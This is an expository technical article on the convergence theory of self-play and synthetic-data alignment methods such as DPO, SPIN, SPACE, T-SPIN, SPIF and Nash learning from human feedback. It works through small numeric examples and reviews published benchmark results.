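# Convergence proofs for self-play and synthetic-data alignment, and what finite neural networks do instead

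## Self-play, synthetic data and what a convergence proof promises

Self-play and synthetic-data methods train a language model on material that the model itself produces. In self-play, the model competes with a copy or an earlier version of itself. In synthetic-data training, it writes responses, a judge grades or filters them, and the responses that are kept become the next training set. Developers use both to align models, which means bringing their behavior closer to what people want, and to improve skills such as mathematics. Several of these methods come with a mathematical proof that repeated rounds converge to a good model. However, the proofs assume an idealized learner, while real training uses a finite neural network with limited data and time. It matters in practice how much of each guarantee still holds for such a network, because these training runs sometimes stall, drift or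 get worse.

The methods grew out of self-play in games and learning from comparisons. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, list Go, chess and poker among the games where self-play produced strategies beyond human expertise. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace learning from comparisons to two groups who independently proposed in 2011 to infer a machine's objective from judgments such as "this behavior is better than that one" instead of from a hand-written numerical reward. Researchers are interested in loops that run without people because human judgments are expensive and, according to Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, may stop being informative once a model is as good as the people who supervise it.

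### The training loop

Most of the methods share one loop. They sample responses from the current model, label them or contrast them with something better, train the model on the result, and start again with the new model. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) give a typical version in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. The current model answers each sampled prompt twice, and a judge picks the better answer. The model that minimizes a loss on a batch of these comparisons is then used to generate the next batch.

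The methods differ mainly in where the label comes from. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a range of examples. STaR keeps the chains of reasoning that end in a correct answer, Constitutional AI checks responses against written safety principles, and other methods take a majority vote over many samples or let the model judge itself, at the risk of amplifying its own biases. SPIN, a self-play method, always labels the human-written response as the winner over the model's own, so it needs no separate judgment. Yang and colleagues' definition of "self-improvement" allows an outside judge, as long as the loop runs without continuing human labels or corrections.

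### Policies, preferences and the DPO loss

A *policy* π is a language model seen as a rule that gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability, π(y|x). The *reference policy* π_ref is a fixed or earlier model, and training penalizes the new policy for departing from it. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · ln [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

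The KL divergence of π from π_ref is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under π_ref. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives A 20% and B 80%. A new policy that gives A 43% and B 57% has a KL divergence of about 0.13 from the reference.

Next comes a model of the judge. The Bradley–Terry model gives every response a hidden reward r and sets the probability that the judge prefers A to B at

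P(A beats B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The probability that the judge picks A over B depends only on the difference between their rewards. If A's reward exceeds B's by ln 3, about 1.1, the judge picks A 75% of the time. The model also excludes preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so some methods drop the model and look for the equilibrium of a game instead.

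Training then seeks the policy with the highest expected reward minus β times the KL penalty, where β sets how strongly the reference holds the policy back. This problem has an exact solution:

π_target(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example, with β = 1, A's odds against B rise from 1:4 to 3:4, which gives A the 43% probability above. With β = 0.1, the odds are multiplied by 3^10, and A's probability rises above 99.99%.

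Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it sums over every possible response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that Z(x) cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. That gives the DPO loss, where y_w is the response the judge preferred and y_l the one it rejected:

L = −ln σ( β · ln [ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β · ln [ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

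The quantity inside σ is a margin that measures how far training has raised the winner relative to the loser. At the start the policy equals the reference, so the margin is zero and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. If A wins 75% of comparisons with B, the average loss is lowest, about 0.56, when σ of A's margin over B is 0.75. That again puts A at 43%. Minimizing a simple classification loss therefore gives the same policy as training a separate reward model and then running reinforcement learning.

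When the loop repeats, π_ref can either stay at the original model or move to the latest one, and this choice changes what the model converges to. Kim and colleagues point out that the tilt compounds with a moving reference, so after K rounds the policy is proportional to the original one times exp(K·r/β). In the example, A's odds triple every round, so its probability rises from 20% to 43%, 69%, 87%, and past 98% by the fifth round. In the limit the model only answers A, although the judge prefers B a quarter of the time. This maximizes expected reward, but Kim and colleagues still call the scheme flawed because they want the model to learn the target distribution, which this model does not retain.

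Kim and colleagues also assume that the judge labels exactly according to the true preferences, and note that otherwise the loop converges to the judge's preferences. A theorem of this kind therefore does not show whether the judge's labels are accurate.

### Four meanings of "it converges"

The weakest claim is that the target is a *fixed point*, meaning that a model already there stays there after another round. This doesn't establish that training ever gets near the target. In the moving-reference loop, the policy that always answers B is also a fixed point, because it gives A probability zero and three times zero is zero. But from any other starting point, the loop moves away from that policy.

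A stronger claim is that the distance to the target shrinks to zero as the rounds continue. That claim alone doesn't limit how many rounds it takes to get close, and real runs are short. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports three rounds in its main experiments and six in an additional one.

The rate of convergence therefore matters, and it varies widely between proofs. Li and colleagues bound their error by a constant times 1/√K after K rounds, so shrinking the bound tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds. Kim and colleagues prove an exponential rate, down to a floor that depends on the batch size. If each round halves the distance to the target, a tenfold improvement above that floor takes three or four more rounds. A large constant can still make a bound weak despite a good rate. The bound of Li and colleagues grows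 with the square of the largest reward allowed, and they note that the original SPIN places no limit on its implicit reward. Some rates are also measured in samples rather than rounds, such as the 1/√n in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a paper on models that judge their own responses.

The last claim concerns which model converges. A rock-paper-scissors player might play only rock, then only paper, then only scissors, and repeat this cycle forever. These strategies average to one third each, although the player never uses that mix in any round. The mix is the game's *Nash equilibrium*: if both players use it, neither gains by changing alone. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that, for a large class of standard learning algorithms, the average strategy converges while the actual strategies cycle or even behave chaotically.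 Theorists call convergence of the average *average-iterate convergence* and convergence of the actual strategies *last-iterate convergence*.

The theorem of Li and colleagues covers the average of the models from all rounds. They acknowledge that practitioners evaluate the last model, and leave a last-iterate proof to future work. To use the average in the theorem, a developer would have to store the model from every round and pick one at random to answer each prompt. The guarantee does not extend to averaging the networks' parameters. The theorem of Kim and colleagues covers the final model, which makes it more useful on this point.

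### Four idealizations, on three responses

In a small example, one prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Their rewards are 0, ln 2 and ln 6, and β is 1. The formula for the target multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 2 and 6, which makes them equal, so the target gives each response a probability of one third. The judge prefers b to a two times in three, c to a six times in seven, and c to b three times in four.

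*Unlimited samples* means that the loss is the population loss, an average over the true distribution, so a proof can use those three win rates as exact numbers. If the reference policy instead generates 100 pairs, then on average 46 contain the same response twice and provide no preference information, 36 compare a with b, 12 compare a with c, and 6 compare b with c. Six comparisons cannot reproduce c's true win rate of three quarters over b, and c wins all six about 18% of the time. Not every theorem needs unlimited samples. Kim and colleagues allow finite batches, provided that each batch exceeds a threshold size.

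*Exact minimization* means that each round reaches the global minimum of its loss. A proof that assumes this can take the minimizer as the next policy and work it out algebraically, without modeling training. If training stops when the margins are halfway to their values at the minimum, c ends up at 19% instead of 33%, and the next batch comes from a policy the proof does not cover. Kim and colleagues can defend the assumption in their setting because the loss there is strongly convex, roughly a bowl with a single lowest point. The loss of a deep network is not strongly convex in general.

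*Realizability* means that some setting of the model's parameters gives the target exactly. A model with a separate adjustable probability for each of the three responses always satisfies this. Suppose instead that the model has a single adjustable number, which multiplies the weight of b by some factor and the weight of c by the square of that factor. The target needs factors of 2 and 6, but doubling b's weight raises c's only fourfold, and raising c's sixfold multiplies b's by about 2.4. No setting gives both, so minimizing the loss produces a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears in the data. Since the data come from the current policy, the compromise can change from round to round. A proof that assumes realizability avoids this problem, because the loss is then lowest at the target. Li and colleagues assume it and concede that it may fail in practice. Kim and colleagues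 remark that without it their results would carry an extra error term.

*Full support* means that every relevant response has a probability above zero. Rafailov and colleagues require the reference policy to have full support because the DPO loss divides by π_ref, and a response that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward. The bound of Li and colleagues depends on full support through a constant, the largest KL divergence from the target to any policy the model can express. That constant is infinite if any of those policies gives zero probability to a response the target can produce.

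Language models nearly always satisfy full support in theory, because the function that turns their scores into probabilities never returns exactly zero. But a response can still be too rare to show up in training. If c starts with a probability of one in a billion, a million pairs have about a 0.2% chance of containing it. Theorists therefore also measure *coverage*, which is how often a policy produces the responses needed for learning.

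With all four idealizations in place, one round of DPO on this small example reaches the target exactly, so a second round is unnecessary. Repeating helps, at least with a fixed reference, because the samples are limited. A batch of 100 pairs from the reference policy contains about 6 comparisons of b with c, while a batch from the target would contain about 22. Each round therefore makes the next one more informative. This mechanism produces the exponential rate that Kim and colleagues prove, but it requires a first batch large enough to move the model in the right direction.

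### Why a language model is not a table

The three-response policy is *tabular*, meaning it has a separate, freely adjustable probability for each response to each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues derive the formula for the target under a similar assumption, with no restriction on which policies are available. A simple count shows that a language model cannot have that freedom.

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) puts a typical vocabulary at about 100,000 tokens, so a single prompt has about 10^15 possible three-token responses. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI described in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). A table with one entry for each of these responses would need more than 300 times as many entries as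 Kimi K3 has parameters. For 100-token responses, it would need about 10^500 entries.

The parameters must therefore serve many prompts and responses. Golowich and colleagues measured how closely these are linked in real models. They arranged (roughly) the logarithms of a model's probabilities in a grid, with the text so far as rows and possible continuations as columns, sampling up to 10,000 of each. Across a wide range of models, the grid was close to *low rank*, meaning that a small number of rows, added together in different proportions, nearly reproduce all the others. They could also generate a coherent continuation of a prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts. The counting argument shows only that some sharing must exist, but their finding suggests far more sharing than that minimum. A training step that raises the probability of one response will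 therefore usually shift others too, including responses to prompts never in the batch.

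## Learning to match human demonstrations by self-play

The simplest target for self-play is a set of demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses. Developers normally use demonstrations for *supervised fine-tuning*, which directly raises the probability of each demonstrated response. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced SPIN to keep improving a model with the same demonstrations after supervised fine-tuning stops helping. They describe SPIN as a game in which the new model learns to distinguish demonstrations from the old model's responses, then takes the old model's place and tries to generate responses that pass for demonstrations. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the mathematics of alignment, classifies SPIN as adversarial imitation, which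 can at best recover a policy as good as the demonstrations.

### One round of SPIN

At the start of a round, the current policy π_t writes a response y′ to each prompt x, which already has a demonstrated response y. The next policy is the one that minimizes the average of

L = −ln σ( λ · ln [ π(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ] − λ · ln [ π(y′|x) / π_t(y′|x) ] )

This is the DPO loss with the demonstration as the winner, the latest model as the reference, and λ in place of β. Chen and colleagues allow other decreasing convex functions in place of −ln σ but use −ln σ in their experiments.

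SPIN always labels the demonstration as the winner, even when the model's response is better, which Li and colleagues note can happen for a sizable share of prompts. Its labels therefore don't show how much better one response is than another, as a judge's win rates would. The policy learns instead from how often each response appears as the demonstration and how often it appears as the generated response. Suppose the demonstrations give response A 60% of the time and B 40%, while the current policy gives each 50%. Then 30% of pairs set a demonstrated A against a generated B, 20% do the reverse, and the other half contain the same response twice. The loss is lowest when A's margin over B is ln(30/20), about 0.41. Because this margin is positive, the policy learns to produce A more often, which is the right direction.

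### What the two theorems prove

Both halves of Theorem 5.2 of Chen and colleagues assume that some setting of the parameters reproduces the demonstration distribution π_data exactly. The first half shows that if the current policy already equals π_data, staying there minimizes the loss for every λ. The proof uses the symmetry between y and y′, which are then two draws from the same distribution. A demonstrated A is paired with a generated B exactly as often as a demonstrated B is paired with a generated A. Any margin that lowers the loss on one of these pairs raises it at least as much on the other, so a margin of zero is best.

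The second half states that if the current policy differs from π_data, keeping it does not minimize the loss for a suitably chosen λ. The proof compares keeping the current policy with switching directly to π_data. For very small λ, switching lowers the loss by an amount proportional to λ times the sum of the KL divergences between the two distributions in each direction. Switching therefore gives a lower loss for every λ below some threshold, but the threshold may depend on the current policy, and the proof does not cover larger values of λ.

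Theorem 5.4 is more informative, because it gives the next policy explicitly for the logistic loss above:

π_next(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · [ π_data(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ]^(1/λ)

The formula follows from the pair-counting argument in the example. For each pair of responses, the best margin is the logarithm of the ratio of how often the pair occurs in one order to how often it occurs in the other, and these margins determine the new policy. The theorem assumes that the population loss is minimized exactly and that the distribution on the right-hand side lies within the model class. The second assumption is a stronger form of realizability than in Theorem 5.2 because it must hold for a new distribution in every round.

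Both are fixed-point results. Theorem 5.2 shows that π_data is a fixed point and, with the right λ, the only one, but it doesn't show that training approaches π_data. Chen and colleagues go further in their discussion, concluding that the process naturally converges to π_data because the update in Theorem 5.4 raises the probability of responses that the policy gives too rarely and lowers the probability of those it gives too often. However, updates in the right direction don't guarantee convergence if the steps are too large.

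### How far an exact step goes

The length of the step follows from Theorem 5.4, although Chen and colleagues do not state the consequence derived here. Take logarithms of the formula and compare any two responses, so that the normalizing constant cancels. Let E_t be the error in their log-ratio, meaning the policy's value of ln(π(A)/π(B)) minus the value in the demonstrations. Then

E_next = (1 − 1/λ) · E_t

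Each exact step multiplies every log-ratio error by the same factor, 1 − 1/λ. The errors shrink only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires λ to be greater than 1/2. At λ = 1, the policy reaches the target in one step. For larger λ, it approaches the target gradually from one side, while for λ between 1/2 and 1 it overshoots by less each time. At exactly 1/2, the policy keeps alternating between two distributions, and below that each overshoot is larger than the last. The table shows the probability of A in the example, where the target is 0.6 and the policy starts at 0.5.

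| λ | Error factor | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −9 | 0.983 | about 10^−14 | almost exactly 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.692 | 0.500 | 0.692 |
| 0.75 | −1/3 | 0.632 | 0.589 | 0.604 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.520 | 0.536 | 0.549 |

Chen and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in all but the last round of their main experiment. This setting makes the policy overshoot its target because λ multiplies the change in the policy before it enters the loss. To produce a margin of 0.41 at λ = 0.1, the log-odds of A have to move by 4.1, ten times the distance to the target. A small coefficient does less harm in ordinary DPO, where it only sharpens the target, than in SPIN, where the target is a fixed distribution.

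Li and colleagues prove a related result in an appendix. When λ is at least 1, each exact SPIN step multiplies KL(π_data ‖ π) by at most 1 − 1/λ. This guarantees that the last iterate converges at an exponential rate, so for exact steps it is much stronger than their main theorem. They conclude that SPIN contracts toward the demonstrations, but their proof doesn't cover the usual setting of λ = 0.1, and the error factor shows that the conclusion fails there.

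In real training, scores rose for several rounds, whereas the model in the first row of the table would be useless because it gives a common response a probability of 10^−14. Real training therefore did not reach the exact minimum of the population loss, as the theorem assumes, and this kept the model usable. A run at λ = 0.1 that stops partway through each step can end up close to the target, although the theorem does not determine where it stops.

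### The published run

Chen and colleagues started with a version of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on about 200,000 dialogues from the UltraChat dataset. They sampled 50,000 of those prompts, generated one response to each, and trained for two passes over the data in each of four rounds, numbered 0 to 3. In this run, OpenAI models had generated the dialogues used as the "human" side of the game, so Mistral-7B was learning to imitate a stronger model's output.

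Over four rounds of SPIN, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 60.80, 62.12, 62.97 and 63.16. Most of the gain came from two benchmarks. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 26.76% to 38.97%, and the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose from 43.73 to 54.90. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about one point. One more pass of supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset lowered the average to 57.23. The difference is hard to explain with the theorems, because the population loss of supervised fine-tuning also has its minimum at π_data. If both methods reached their minimum, they would produce the same model. The advantage of SPIN must therefore come from how the two methods train on finite data.

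The gains per round shrank from 2.66 points to 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19. Chen and colleagues read this as the model reaching a limiting point, as the theory predicts. But they also cut the peak learning rate from 5×10^−7 to 1×10^−7 starting in the third round, and raised λ (which they call β in the experiments) from 0.1 to 5.0 in the fourth. Both changes shorten the steps, so part of the flattening may come from the schedule. The gain had already halved from 2.66 to 1.32 before either change, which suggests that the schedule doesn't explain all of the slowdown.

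Other results are also evidence that the model had not reached the target when its scores plateaued. When Chen and colleagues trained the final model further with DPO on 62,000 comparisons labeled by GPT-4, its average score rose another 0.89 points to 64.05, so the network had room to improve. The model's responses also still differed recognizably from the demonstrations. For example, one prompt is about how economic growth in Horsham, an English town, compares with that of its neighbors. The demonstration gives a disclaimer instead of figures and suggests official statistics. The third-round model's response opens with a similar disclaimer but then gives a projected growth rate of 2.3% a year, which it attributes to a report by the consultancy PwC.

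Repeating the loop helped more than training longer on the first round's data. The longer training gave most of its benefit within two passes and never matched the results of the second round, in which the model trained on new responses.

From the second round on, Chen and colleagues also included the synthetic responses from the previous round, which doubled the training set to 100,000 pairs. The generated responses then no longer came from the reference policy alone, so the theorem describes only the first round of the published experiment. For later rounds, the same pair-counting argument gives an exact step proportional to π_t · (π_data/π_mix)^(1/λ), where π_mix is the mixture that produced the generated responses. With this step, the target is not a fixed point until the older responses match it too. In the two-response example, suppose the policy has just reached the target of 0.6,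 but half of the generated responses still come from the earlier policy at 0.5. At λ = 0.1, the exact step would move the policy from 0.6 to 0.92.

### Why longer runs of SPIN decline

Two later papers with the same first author, *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), ran SPIN for five rounds and found that its scores peak in the third. Each proposes a new loss as a remedy. Both train on 50,000 UltraChat examples and average scores over ten benchmarks, though not the same ten.

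| Method and starting model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, Mistral-7B (SPACE benchmarks) | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| SPACE, Mistral-7B | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| SPIN, Zephyr-7B (SPACE benchmarks) | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
| SPACE, Zephyr-7B | 44.88 | 47.42 | 48.06 | 48.46 | 48.69 | 49.00 |
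| SPIN, Zephyr-7B (T-SPIN benchmarks) | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN, Zephyr-7B | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

Zephyr-7B here is the same fine-tuned Mistral model that Chen and colleagues started from. The two Zephyr runs of SPIN are probably not independent evidence, because their third-round scores are identical on all eight benchmarks that the papers share. Still, the decline also appears on Mistral-7B. The original run shows no decline, but it had only four rounds, and the last two used the lower learning rate.

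Both papers give the same diagnosis. As the model improves, its responses come to resemble the demonstrations. If y′ equals y, the two terms inside the SPIN loss cancel, so the loss is constant and every policy is equally good. This is correct for a pair of identical responses, but a policy can match the demonstrations without producing identical pairs. Matching means that y and y′ follow the same distribution, and two draws from one distribution usually differ. If the demonstrations and the policy both give response A 60% of the time and B otherwise, 48% of pairs differ. Averaged over those pairs, the logistic loss is lowest at a margin of zero, so staying at the target minimizes it, as Theorem 5.2 requires. The diagnosis would hold for a linear loss, because the effects of positive and negative margins would cancel exactly.

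A weaker version of the diagnosis still holds. Near the target, the penalty for moving away is proportional to λ², so it is very small at λ = 0.1. If the matched policy in the example drifts from 0.6 to 0.7, the average loss rises by about 0.012 at λ = 1 but only about 0.0001 at λ = 0.1. Each individual pair still pushes the policy toward its demonstrated response, and these pushes cancel only over an unlimited sample. A nearly matched model could therefore drift because sampling noise outweighs the weak pull back to the target. This explanation differs from the claim that the loss doesn't favor the target at all, and it would call for different remedies, such as more samples or a larger λ.

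### SPACE: separate rewards

SPACE classifies each response separately as a demonstration or a generated response, instead of comparing responses in pairs. Its loss uses the ratio π/(π + π_t), which would be the probability that a response is a demonstration if π were the demonstration distribution and both kinds of response were equally common. Training raises this ratio on demonstrations and lowers it on generated responses. The technique comes from *noise-contrastive estimation*, an older method that learns a distribution by learning to distinguish its samples from those of a known distribution.

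Wang and colleagues prove that the minimizer of the population loss is π_data for any opponent π_t. This is stronger than a fixed-point result, because an exact learner reaches the target in one round from any starting policy with full support. Their second theorem, that a policy at the target stays there, is a special case of the first. The proofs minimize over all distributions, so the conclusion applies to a network only if π_data lies within its model class. Since later rounds would not improve an exact learner, the benefit of repetition in the experiments has to come from limited data or incomplete training.

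In the exact theory, SPACE has no advantage over SPIN at λ = 1, because both reach π_data in one iteration. Comparing the two at that setting would help show whether SPACE's higher scores come from the separate rewards or from the larger coefficient on the log-ratio.

Wang and colleagues report one direct sign of trouble in SPIN. They measure a response's reward as the log-ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. During the first round, the average reward of the demonstrations fell. The reward of the generated responses fell faster, so the margin between them grew and the loss went down. Under SPACE, the reward of the demonstrations rose in the first round and then stayed near zero.

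The fall matters because supervised fine-tuning maximizes the average log-probability of the demonstrations. When this average drops, KL(π_data ‖ π) grows, so by that measure SPIN moved the model away from the distribution it was meant to match, at least on the training data. One possible cause of the falling rewards is overshooting, since an exact step at λ = 0.1 produces the same pattern. When the policy in the example jumps from 0.5 to 0.983, the average log-ratio is −0.95 for demonstrations and −1.35 for generated responses. Another possible cause is that a network cannot lower the probability of one response without affecting similar ones.

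Wang and colleagues also tested sample size by generating one, three or seven responses per demonstration. The larger sets helped in the first round, when Mistral-7B's average scores were 50.18, 51.25 and 51.06. By the third round they made almost no difference, with scores of 51.83, 51.83 and 51.75. This suggests that a shortage of generated responses does not explain why SPACE's gains slow down. The experiments did not vary the number of demonstrations, which stayed at 50,000.

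### T-SPIN: an anchor in the first model

T-SPIN adds a third response to each example, written by the model as it was before self-play began. The first term of its loss raises the demonstration's reward above that of the current model's response. The second term, with a weight of 0.1, raises the reward of the current model's response above that of the original model's. This second comparison is meant to stay informative after the first no longer is. T-SPIN also drops the reference policy, so the reward of a response is its log-probability.

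Wang and colleagues prove less about T-SPIN than the other papers do about their methods, and neither of their two results shows that training approaches the demonstrations. The first gives the opponent's best policy in closed form, for a game in which the opponent also earns a bonus for variety. They choose the class of reward functions so that a network can represent that policy, so this step does not assume that the model class contains π_data. The second is a formula for the gradient.

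An exact learner would leave the target. Without a reference policy, once the model matches the demonstrations, the first term pushes the margin between the probabilities themselves toward zero, which moves all responses toward equal probability. In the two-response example with the paper's settings, the first exact step goes from 0.5 to 0.6, which is correct only because the starting policy is uniform, and the second goes back to about 0.51. This calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that T-SPIN lacks even the fixed-point property of SPIN. Something other than convergence to π_data must therefore explain its steady gains in practice.

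The case for dropping the reference policy has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues found that in nearly half of SPIN's training pairs, the demonstration had a higher reward but a lower log-probability than the generated response, which they treat as a misalignment between training and generation. But if the model matched the demonstrations perfectly, the generated response would still be more probable in about half of the pairs that differ in probability, because both responses would come from the same distribution. A model that consistently gives demonstrations higher probability than its own samples, as one trained with T-SPIN does, has not matched them.

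Their ablation is evidence that the third response speeds up progress, but not clear evidence that it prevents decline. Without it, the average fell from 39.75 to 39.45 in the second round, then rose to 41.63, 41.64 and 41.79. The average rose more slowly than with full T-SPIN, but it did not peak and then fall as SPIN's did. Some individual benchmarks were less steady. GSM8K accuracy, for example, dropped from 36.20% to 29.89% in the second round before it recovered.

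### SPIF: bounded rewards

Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the size of SPIN's rewards. They measured the gradient norm, which is roughly how strongly the loss pushes on the parameters at each step. Under SPIN it began near 10^4 and quickly fell to about 10^−4. This fall is more likely to mean that the model had learned to separate almost every training pair than that it had converged to the target. The slope of the logistic loss shrinks as the margin grows, and a fall of eight orders of magnitude corresponds to margins of about 19 if the rest of the gradient keeps its size. Convergence is less likely because individual pairs would still push the parameters in opposite directions near the target, and those pushes would not cancel so closely in a batch of 32 or 64 pairs.

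In the two-response example, the best margin is finite because A appears both as a demonstration and as a generated response. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, so in a finite dataset the same text almost never appears as both. The loss on the training pairs can then fall toward zero as the margins grow without limit, even though the population loss may have its minimum elsewhere. In that case, minimizing the training loss exactly would be harmful.

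Their method, SPIF, replaces the logistic loss with a squared error. It pulls the scaled log-ratio β · ln(π/π_t) toward +1/c on demonstrations and toward −1/c on generated responses, where β plays the part of SPIN's λ and c is a setting. Margins that grow past these values raise the loss again. Li and colleagues derive the squared error from the Pearson χ² divergence, which measures the squared relative difference between two distributions. They show that the best reward for a response is

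r(y) = (1/c) · ( π_data(y) − π(y) ) / ( π_data(y) + π(y) )

so it always lies between −1/c and 1/c. In their runs SPIF's gradient norm stayed between about 10 and 100.

Their main theorem concerns a game between a policy and a reward function chosen to score demonstrations above the policy's responses. It bounds the duality gap, which is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to its best strategy against the other's current one. The bound grows with the square of the largest reward, so limiting the size of rewards tightens it. The theorem assumes that the policy is realizable and that the reward class still contains the true reward after this limit is imposed. It also replaces the logistic function with a linear one, so it does not cover the original SPIN.

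The bound is too loose to guarantee anything at the settings used in the experiments. The proof bounds the policy's share of the gap by R²/(2β) plus another positive term, where R is the largest reward. Li and colleagues set c to 2, so R is 0.5, and they set β to 0.001. The first term alone is then 125, but the gap between two players with rewards between −0.5 and 0.5 cannot exceed 2. The theorem requires β to grow with the square root of the number of rounds.

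A bounded reward does not guarantee a short step either, because the policy changes by the reward divided by β. With the published settings and the squared error alone, a derivation like the one for SPIN gives an error factor of about −249 near the target, far worse than SPIN's −9. But Li and colleagues also add a penalty on the squared log-ratio between successive policies. With the penalty in the form used in the practical version of their loss, the factor is about 0.5, so each exact round would halve the error. In the two-response example, the policy would go from 0.5 to 0.55.

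In real training, however, removing the penalty lowered the average score on four benchmarks only from 66.7 to 66.0 after three rounds on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The version without the penalty can't have been taking anything close to exact steps. As with SPIN, the results in practice depend on where training stops, which the theory leaves out.

SPIF's advantage over the other methods is fairly consistent but small. On the same model and benchmarks, the average score was 63.2 before training and 64.9 after supervised fine-tuning. After three rounds, it was 64.8 with SPIN, 65.7 with SPACE, and 66.7 with SPIF. On the larger Qwen3-14B, SPIF gained about 1.1 points over the starting model, and SPIN about 0.4. SPIN improved in each of the three rounds on Qwen3-4B, which fits the five-round results, where the decline began in the fourth round.

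Li and colleagues also ran SPIF for six rounds on Qwen3-4B. The average score rose through the third round and then leveled off. They kept the same settings in every round, so a change of schedule between rounds cannot explain this plateau, as it might for SPIN's. They attribute it to a limit on any imitation method, since a model that matches its demonstrations has nothing more to learn from them. That would explain the plateau if the model had matched its demonstrations, but four benchmark scores do not measure how close its responses were to them. The scores could also have leveled off because the network had learned all it could from 50,000 examples, even if its responses were still far from the distribution that produced those examples.

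## Self-play toward a preference equilibrium

SPIN needs demonstrations to imitate. Developers who only have a judge that compares responses can't always aim for the response that beats all others, because there may not be one. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three annotators. From best to worst, the first annotator ranks three responses C, A, B, the second B, C, A, and the third A, B, C. Each annotator is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent such a cycle in the pooled preferences.

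Repeatedly training the best response to the current policy doesn't help here, because the best responses cycle. If the policy always answers A, the best response is to always answer C, which wins two thirds of comparisons. The best response to C is B, and the best response to B is A again. A policy that gives each response one third of the probability wins exactly half of its comparisons against any opponent, so no opponent beats it.

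Munos and colleagues therefore treat alignment as a *preference game* between two policies. They write P(π ≻ π′) for the probability that the judge prefers a response from π to one from π′. Each player maximizes its win rate, and the two win rates sum to one. A Nash equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy.

They also argue that an equilibrium represents a divided population better than a reward does. In another of their examples, the preferences of three equally large groups form a cycle, and the equilibrium gives each response one third. If one group shrinks from 33.3% to 30.3% of the population, the equilibrium moves to 34.8%, 34.8% and 30.3%. Maximizing a Bradley–Terry reward would put all the probability on one response, and on a different one if the same group grew slightly instead. How much this matters depends on how far real preferences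 depart from the Bradley–Terry model. On a dataset of human comparisons between summaries, dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption made little difference. A preference model without it agreed with people about 78% of the time, and a reward model of the same size about 76%.

### Circling around the equilibrium

A standard way to look for the equilibrium is the *multiplicative-weights* update, which raises the probability of responses that do well against the current policy:

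π_next(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp( η · P(y ≻ π_t) )

Here P(y ≻ π_t) is the average win rate of response y against the current policy, and η is the step size. Suppose the policy in the three-annotator example starts at 40% A, 30% B and 30% C, and η is 6. A wins 50% of comparisons against this policy, B wins 48.3% and C wins 51.7%. The update multiplies their weights by e^3, e^2.9 and e^3.1, which gives 39.9%, 27.1% and 33.1% after normalization. The table continues the calculation. Its last column shows how often the strongest possible opponent would beat each policy.

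| Policy | A | B | C | Best opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 51.7% |
| After round 3 | 32.9% | 25.0% | 42.1% | 51.5% |
| After round 6 | 19.9% | 39.7% | 40.4% | 53.4% |
| After round 9 | 29.2% | 53.6% | 17.2% | 56.1% |
| After round 12 | 64.9% | 21.0% | 14.1% | 57.3% |
| Average of all 13 policies | 34.7% | 35.6% | 29.7% | 51.0% |

The lead passes from A to C to B and back to A. A then has 65%, up from 40%, so the policy is spiraling away from the equilibrium. The average of the policies, however, stays near one third each. In every round, the logarithm of A's weight changes in proportion to B's share minus C's share. So if A's weight returned exactly to its starting value, B and C would have had the same average share. Because the policy spirals outward, this is only approximately true, but smaller steps reduce the error.

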